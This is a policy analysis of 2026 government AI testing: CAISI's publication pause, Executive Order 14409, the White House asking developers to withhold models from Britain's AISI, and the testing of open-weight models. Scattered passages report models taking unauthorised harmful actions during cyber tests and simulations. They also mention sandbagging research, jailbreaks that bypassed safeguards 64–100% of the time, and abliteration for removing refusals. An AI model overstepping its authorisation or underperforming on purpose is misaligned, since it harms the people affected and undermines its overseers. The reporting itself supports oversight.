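The testers' own government can block publication even when a developer has no objection. In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. The pause was meant to last while the government put the new executive order into effect. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing its results with other agencies.

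The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute over territory, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain why the reports had to stop.

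Executive Order 14409 also moves control of some results to the intelligence agencies. It sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026) notes in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Even the company that lent the model might therefore not see the full result.

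Budd, a Republican senator, agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential. But he argued that public findings help researchers and companies, and that CAISI had done useful work by publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. Its 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, described security weaknesses that could matter to businesses considering the company's models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

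A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers and show foreign governments what American testers can measure. But testers can leave those details out. The o1 report gave success rates and described methods in general terms, and AISI still publishes its results on models far more dangerous than o1. The need to protect details is therefore a weak reason to stop publishing entirely.

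CAISI did not stop publishing entirely. In July 2026 it and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, including the finding that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI has since released draft testing guidance. But in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so the Kimi assessment looks like an exception. It covered a foreign company's model, and CAISI had a foreign partner that was still publishing.

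CAISI now publishes less even about Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked for the specific reasons for the change by 1 September.

He also asked about the missing web page on which the Commerce Department had announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The link stopped working on 11 May, six days after the announcement. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that it later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to her questions. The removal, which the department has not explained, may have been routine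 web editing, and it matters less than the halt because NIST's website also carried the announcement.

### CAISI and the White House

In April 2026, before it stopped the reports, the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. SecureWorld reported that officials had raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

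It is reasonable to worry about a tester's ties to a company whose models he will judge. But the administration was in conflict with Anthropic, so its staff could easily conclude that seeming friendly to the company would hurt their careers. That would make it harder for them to test Anthropic's models fairly.

The White House's role then grew. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

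The informal reporting that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November may have been part of the same plan or a separate arrangement. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House didn't address specific questions about CAISI in its response. The White House instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had asked his science advisers to write, and promised continued American leadership.

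Critics fear that the arrangement will politicise CAISI's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts.

People who favour closer ties can point to how little influence CAISI had before. It seems to have tested Anthropic's powerful new model a few days before the government restricted it in June, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president mattered far more. Decision-makers may find staff who work in the White House harder to ignore.

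Britain's AISI is close to its government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. Transformer counts these links as a source of AISI's influence. So close ties to government don't by themselves show that a testing team has lost its independence.

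The bigger problem is that CAISI's closer ties came at the same time as the halt to its reports. Outside researchers need published reports to compare a testing team's results with the developer's system card and with other tests, which may help them notice a finding that seems too mild. Largely the same officials would oversee CAISI's staff, promote the American AI industry and decide what the public sees. No one has reported that these officials changed a finding, but it would now be very hard for an outsider to discover such a change.

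This leaves Americans relying more on what developers publish about themselves. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration hadn't explained how it would check that they were following the pact.

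## What happens when a developer or a government withholds a model?

AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it can lose access to a model without anyone breaking a contract. In its early days, AISI missed some models because companies hadn't shared them. In 2026 the US government also began deciding who could use the strongest American models, which made it harder to tell whether the company or the government had withheld a model. The difference matters to Britain because it can persuade a reluctant company by offering to find flaws the company wants to fix, but that offer is much less persuasive when the company's own government has told it to wait.

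### Late access in 2024

In April 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers still hadn't let AISI test their newest models before release, although no government was holding the models back. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June, but OpenAI may not have.

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them, according to AISI's blog. That November they published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is the first pre-release test of a named model on the blog, although AISI had reported starting such tests in February. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed a month later.

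There is no public list of the models that AISI asked for and didn't get, so outsiders can't measure how much harm the delays did, though it was probably modest. Even at the end of 2024, o1 solved fewer than half of the public hacking challenges that the American institute gave it, so a model that AISI didn't test then was much less dangerous than one it didn't test in 2026.

### Britain gets Mythos Preview and Europe waits

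Early access became more valuable once models could carry out whole attacks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. AISI tested it before that limited release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version, which completed both of the institute's cyber ranges.

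ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent months in talks with Anthropic before it received Mythos 5 and began testing in the first half of September. Anthropic had already released the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and ENISA still had no access to it.

As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic itself chose its early partners in April. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that until July developers decided which companies and agencies could use their most powerful models.

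AISI may have got access first because it had tested Anthropic's models for years. Regulation may also have played a part. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. This explains ENISA's wait less well, since ENISA doesn't enforce the EU's AI law. RUSI also sees Anthropic's decision to widen access to Mythos on 2 June as partly an attempt to make amends with European organisations.

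In the meantime, European officials could read AISI's published results but couldn't run their own tests, for instance on software that European public services use.

### Executive Order 14409

On the day Anthropic widened access to Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Much of the order is about defending government networks, but its third section creates a way for the US government to examine new models before almost anyone else. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the following process with other parts of government:

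1. The agencies develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes that determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
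4. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose which trusted partners get early access.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so the government can't use the section to block a release.

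The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, who might be companies that run critical infrastructure. The public launch could come later.

The order doesn't mention foreign governments. An allied testing team could presumably count as a trusted partner, but the US government would help to choose it and would already have reviewed the model. If a developer finished a model five weeks before launch and the American review took the full 30 days, AISI would have five days left, while its plan for a standard test allowed one to two weeks. It would have to cut the test short or get permission to work alongside the Americans.

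The section doesn't give CAISI a role of its own either, though it lists CAISI's parent agency, NIST, among the bodies the lead agencies are to consult.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several weaknesses in the order. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new funding. The review could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. It would also put sensitive details about many companies' models into federal systems, making those systems a more attractive target for hackers.

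RUSI objects mainly to the secrecy. The EU's AI Office can also demand to evaluate a model, but its powers are in a published law. Under the American order, a company or a foreign government can't see the threshold that decides which models get special treatment. The NSA has a fair reason to keep the threshold secret, because adversaries would learn from it what American testers can measure. But secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials have applied the threshold evenly, or whether a model they held back from an ally crossed it.

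The agencies had until 1 August to produce the voluntary framework, but in September CBS News reported that it was still unpublished. So when the White House asked developers that month to keep models from British testers, outsiders couldn't compare the request with it. They couldn't tell whether the framework covered allied governments, or how long an American review normally took.

### The export-control directive

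Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much blunter tool, export controls, on Anthropic. These are binding laws that let the US government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June, according to RUSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the version for general use, three days earlier. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended both models for everyone.

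The government cited national security as its reason. It was also in a dispute with Anthropic over a jailbreak. Anthropic thought the flaw might be narrow, while officials feared that adversaries could exploit it.

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web. The dispute ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to an earlier ITPro account linked in the magazine's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The executive order had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic offered more of it while its main products were under a ban, so the offer was not really voluntary. RUSI made a similar point while the directive was still in force, arguing that a government can command what a company now offers freely.

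The directive made no exception for allied testers, so on its face it applied to AISI's staff. It isn't public whether they lost access. eWeek reports that after an American review only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5, but that AISI was still allowed to test it. AISI (2026) confirms that it was testing the model in July, when the model took unauthorised actions against real people during a cyber test. Any gap in AISI's access therefore lasted at most about seven weeks.

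Other foreign users lost more, because they had nobody to negotiate an exception. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the directive. RUSI thinks the episode will push governments towards building their own models, since it showed that an ally could lose access to an American one overnight.

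By July the White House was also influencing access to models that no export control covered. CNBC's sources said the administration was telling developers which companies and organisations could have their newest models, and CNBC reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, since a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may treat a request to restrict a release much like a refusal to approve it.

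### September 2026

#### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable, which blocks sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lets vetted researchers do that work, but Anthropic said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible.

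AISI didn't get the model before launch. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later, saying that it had never happened before with a major model and that comparable American organisations had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access.

British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. In public, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the previous week.

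#### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had been among the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment.

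The story came two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to AISI. Neither company has confirmed that AISI did not get these models, so the evidence is weaker than for Mythos 5.1.

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

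Checking American systems first makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software will find some in government networks, and defenders need time to fix them before more people can use the model. But this justifies delaying a commercial release more than delaying a test by a close ally. AISI's testers normally use a closed model through the developer's servers and don't hold its weights, so giving them access lets only a few dozen more people use it. They also report the flaws they find to the developer. The American argument would be stronger if AISI's systems were insecure, and the July incident gave Washington some reason to ask whether they are.

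The claim that this was standing policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before release around the start of September. That testing could fit the policy if American testers had finished with the model first, because the request concerned the order of testing. In that case, the rule already existed but had little effect until an American review ran right up to a launch. The policy may instead have been new, and the official may have been presenting it as routine.

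#### Whose decision was it?

If AISI missed Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the White House request is the obvious explanation, because two competing companies held back at the same time.

The case of Mythos 5.1 is less clear. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request, and Anthropic's launch announcement tied wider access to its talks with the US government. Butcher (2026), summarising British newspaper reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. But no one has published the date of the request. The first report of it came more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, and OpenAI was still working with AISI around the time of the launch.

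eWeek asks why Mythos 5.1 was different from Mythos 5, which had also been limited to American organisations and which AISI had tested anyway. One possible answer is the July incident. eWeek reports that Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. That would have given the company a reason of its own to keep a new and more capable model away from AISI for a while. No one has reported that this was the reason.

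The government's influence still seems the more likely main cause. Anthropic had lost its newest products to a government order less than three months earlier and had been in a long dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little power to refuse a request. If so, Anthropic may have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI without anyone in Washington having to ask about that model. The company's choice would then be almost impossible to separate from the government's.

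#### One model or a policy?

When Mythos 5.1 was the only model withheld from AISI, there was good reason not to be alarmed. AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic had given it Mythos Preview in April. The Next Web pointed out that withholding one model might be an isolated decision, and said Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. But if Anthropic withheld that model too and OpenAI did the same, it said, AISI would be losing the access its work depends on.

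The reassuring interpretation failed that test within the month. The White House official described a policy, and both companies apparently went ahead with their next launches without AISI's involvement.

Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so may see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thought any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than the next two years was "unserious".

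Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more worried about safety than about Britain's standing. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If AISI has to wait for CAISI, a model may reach customers after a less thorough test than the two governments could have given it together. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that testing should be compulsory. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, which suggests that an unrelated dispute could affect AISI's access.

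### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says the change allows American developers to give Britain early access without displeasing the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

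The Telegraph attributed Britain's continued access to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the country's AI minister. Narayan told Bloomberg that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

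His caution makes sense because there is no published agreement behind the reversal, and accounts of what it covers differ. Butcher writes that Washington restored access to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the September reports named only the last two. It is also unclear whether American testers still go first. If they do, AISI could still run out of time before a launch, even if nobody asks a company to withhold a model.

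The two governments still disagree about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised at the UN in September to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards, while Trump favours letting American developers regulate themselves. The day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan argued in a speech that developers couldn't be left to do so.

### What AISI missed

The table sets out what is publicly known about AISI's access to the main American models of 2026.

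| Model | Launch | AISI's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Tested before release, then given a newer version |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Probably had it before release, and was testing it in July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Tested before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not given it before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly held back, but neither company has confirmed this |
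| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested before release with safeguards off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Tested before release with safeguards off |

The entry for Mythos 5 is an inference. The Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a developer had withheld from AISI before launch, which implies that AISI had seen Mythos 5 before its launch.

It isn't known whether AISI later got any of the September models. By late October, its blog listed no tests of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. This is weak evidence that AISI never tested them, because it doesn't publish everything it tests. ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 is the only clear case of a European public body receiving a model late.

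The request seems to have covered only new models. On 28 September, while the request was still in force, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This suggests that OpenAI hadn't cut off access to a model AISI already had, and that the threat of losing access hadn't noticeably softened what AISI published about OpenAI's products.

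Access had clearly resumed by November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mainly covers that model.

### What was lost

AISI lost little testing time in the dispute. The reported reversal came about 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1 and 17 days after Politico's story. From 1 September, AISI could also have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer and learned something about the underlying model, which Fable 5.1 shares with Mythos 5.1. But Fable blocks the sensitive cyber and biology work that Mythos allows, which would have hidden much of what AISI most wanted to measure.

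The bigger loss was the chance to change Mythos 5.1 before people used it. In 2025 Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after AISI and CAISI found ways round them, some of them before release. No one can say whether AISI would have found anything similar in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic restricted the model to vetted American organisations, which limited the harm from any flaw that AISI might have caught.

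The public also lost an independent check on Anthropic's figures. The company reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. AISI was well placed to check the figures because it had found Mythos 5 behaving badly in its own tests a few weeks earlier. American testers may have checked them, but CAISI was publishing very little by then.

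The losses from the other three September models are harder to judge, because it is unclear whether AISI missed them and nobody has published what a test would have found. Missing them would probably have mattered less than missing Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged too sensitive for general sale.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was worse off than Britain, which had results from Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in the summer while ENISA was still negotiating access. By the time ENISA could test Mythos 5, American organisations were using the next version. ENISA could still learn about the risks from the older model, but its findings came too late to influence how Anthropic released it.

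## What can testers do with open-weight models that anyone can download?

ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, but any government can download an open-weight model on the day its developer publishes the weights. In 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). AISI and CAISI have both tested these companies' models, though neither has announced a testing agreement with them. Because the developer no longer controls access, the main limit on a test is computing power.

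### What testers gain from having the weights

A team that runs the model itself doesn't send its test questions to the developer, so it doesn't need the developer to promise not to log them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists this privacy among the benefits of open weights. Another benefit is that the developer can't change or withdraw the team's copy of the model. In 2030, a team could run a newly invented test on a 2026 model to check for dangers that earlier tests missed.

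Testers can also remove the safeguards. The download doesn't include the filters that surround a closed model, and testers can remove refusals through further training or "abliteration", which finds the pattern in a model's activations associated with refusing and edits the weights to remove it. Open weights also allow white-box research, which is why AISI's sandbagging game used a Llama model.

Testers can publish results on open-weight models without the developer's approval, and other testers can check those results on the same model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a detailed report on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026. The institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

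The testers' own government can still hold back a report. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not reach a decision.

### How governments have run the tests

The table covers the main tests for which AISI or CAISI has published results since late 2025.

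| Model | Tester and date | Where the model ran | Budget per attempt | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Modest gain on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Cloud GPUs | Up to 1 million weighted tokens | About 8 months behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | CAISI's own cloud servers | Up to 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages | Level with a US model 6 months older |
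| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, July 2026 | Not on the developers' services | 2.5 million tokens, or 100 million on cyber ranges | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | A hosted service, before the weights came out | 100 million tokens on a cyber range | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detail about the set-up. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, using three types of Nvidia GPU, rather than through Z.ai's own service. It checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks.

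CAISI's budgets look smaller than AISI's, but the two count tokens differently. In CAISI's weighted total, each token the model writes counts in full. Input counts for 25% the first time the model reads it and 2% each time after that. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 tokens of new material has used less than a third of a million-token budget. The rest would let it reread about 34 million tokens.

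CAISI made little use of its freedom to modify GLM-5.2. It left the model's built-in refusals in place and warned that its safeguard results therefore showed only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. The refusals hardly affected the hacking tests. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build exploits as an agent. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but did it when asked again. AISI did no special elicitation either, and thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do.

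Both institutes still needed developers to measure how far open models trail closed ones, because testers have to run the closed models on the same tasks. CAISI ran the American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which only the developers could allow.

#### Checking a developer's figures

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why outside testing is useful. DeepSeek's results put the model about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included PortBench, its own private software test, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained the model on that test's answers. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on GPQA, a public science test, where V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%.

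CAISI's job includes helping American developers, so it has a motive to find Chinese models weak. Its reports on cost are some evidence that it doesn't skew its results. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but eight months later CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks on the same weights, but not PortBench.

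CAISI has also tested for propaganda. It found that, on questions about contested topics, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Khanna complained that CAISI's later reports no longer included this kind of result.

#### Kimi K3, before and after the weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July, so they had to test the model on someone else's servers, which limited them to a few of their cyber tests.

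The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts.

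CAISI's own report that month had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on ExploitBench instead of 24%, so differences of a few points don't mean much. The large gap to the best American models is more reliable. AISI planned to test K3 again, on the same basis as other open models, once the weights were released. TechInformed notes that Moonshot released them under a custom licence, so open weights may still come with conditions.

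### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI measured the gap by finding the closed model that each open model matched and comparing their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which ranged from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

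On the range The Last Ones, with ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has few ranges, so it treats this result as weaker evidence. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because it can't do the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on the short tasks, which can be too few to show what newer models can do. It therefore repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The gap between open and closed models was 6 to 10 months in 2025, so it seems to have narrowed.

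Other estimates fall in a similar range but differ on where the gap is widest. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models trail by six to seven months on cyber tasks, but by an average of four months across all subjects since January 2026. These figures depend heavily on the choice of tests and on whether a closed model has just made a big jump.

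In July AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about three weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private. They also write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, putting GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

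### The hardware for one model

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), and GLM-5.3 has the same design. Both are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. This makes them faster, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may use different ones.

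The memory needed to hold a model is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. CAISI used a one-byte format because Z.ai seemed to use it for its own customers. The unreduced version takes two bytes per weight. Retraining the whole model takes much more memory, because a standard method also stores a correction and two running averages for every weight. At two bytes per number, the total is eight bytes per weight.

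Each Isambard-AI chip holds 96 gigabytes, and each node has four chips. The third column below gives the fewest chips that can hold the data. The fourth rounds that up to whole nodes and adds one more node for working memory, such as the text the model is reading. The final column shows how long a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours would last on that many nodes.

| Use | Memory | Chips to hold it | Chips in practice | Gateway award lasts |
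| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running, one byte per weight | 753 GB | 8 | 12 | 35 days |
| Running, two bytes per weight | 1,506 GB | 16 | 20 | 21 days |
| Retraining every weight | 6,024 GB | 63 | 68 | 6 days |

The 35-day award is probably enough to repeat AISI's test of GLM-5.2. The 70 short tasks would use at most 875 million tokens, and ten runs on The Last Ones would use another billion. Spread over the award, this is about 600 tokens a second, mostly text the agent is rereading, which takes little computing. At 50 million tokens per attempt on all 96 tasks, the total would be 13 times as large, and the award would probably run out.

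An outside researcher could check a government's basic result with the smallest type of award, but that award wouldn't cover a check at the budgets AISI now prefers. Retraining can cost less than the table suggests, because testers can train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

Token prices are a minor problem by comparison. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's actual costs may differ because it didn't run the open models on their developers' own services.

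### What open models can't replace

A government that tested only open models would learn about new dangers four to eight months late. Defenders have about that long to prepare before an attacker can get similar abilities without safeguards, so the delay would use up most of their preparation time. Testing open models also doesn't show whether the safeguards on a closed product work.

Testing published weights also comes too late to affect the decision to publish them. A developer that learns of a flaw in a closed model can add a filter, ban users or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of these things to copies of an open model that people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones, but it still requires the developer's cooperation.

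Some developers leave a gap between launching a model and publishing its weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outside testers could use a gap like this, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but the developer decides how long it lasts. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out.

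### The American exemption

On 4 August 2026, US officials showed AI companies the voluntary testing framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Under a separate clause, the framework cannot be read as restricting open models after their release.

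The reports of the exemption quoted no official reason for it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), an AFP story, described the likely aim as keeping the United States competitive with China. Trump had said the week before that he didn't want restrictions to put the country in second place. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave another explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying the administration seemed to fear a few closed American companies dominating AI more than Chinese competition.

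Including open models in the framework would also have added few of the strongest ones, because those are mostly Chinese and the framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with Washington. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

That argument is weaker for American developers of open models, such as Nvidia and Meta, which might well have agreed to take part. If one of them built an open model as capable as the best closed ones, the framework would not give the government an early look at it, even though an open release is the one kind that nobody can reverse. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, made a different objection, that the exemption could help Chinese developers.

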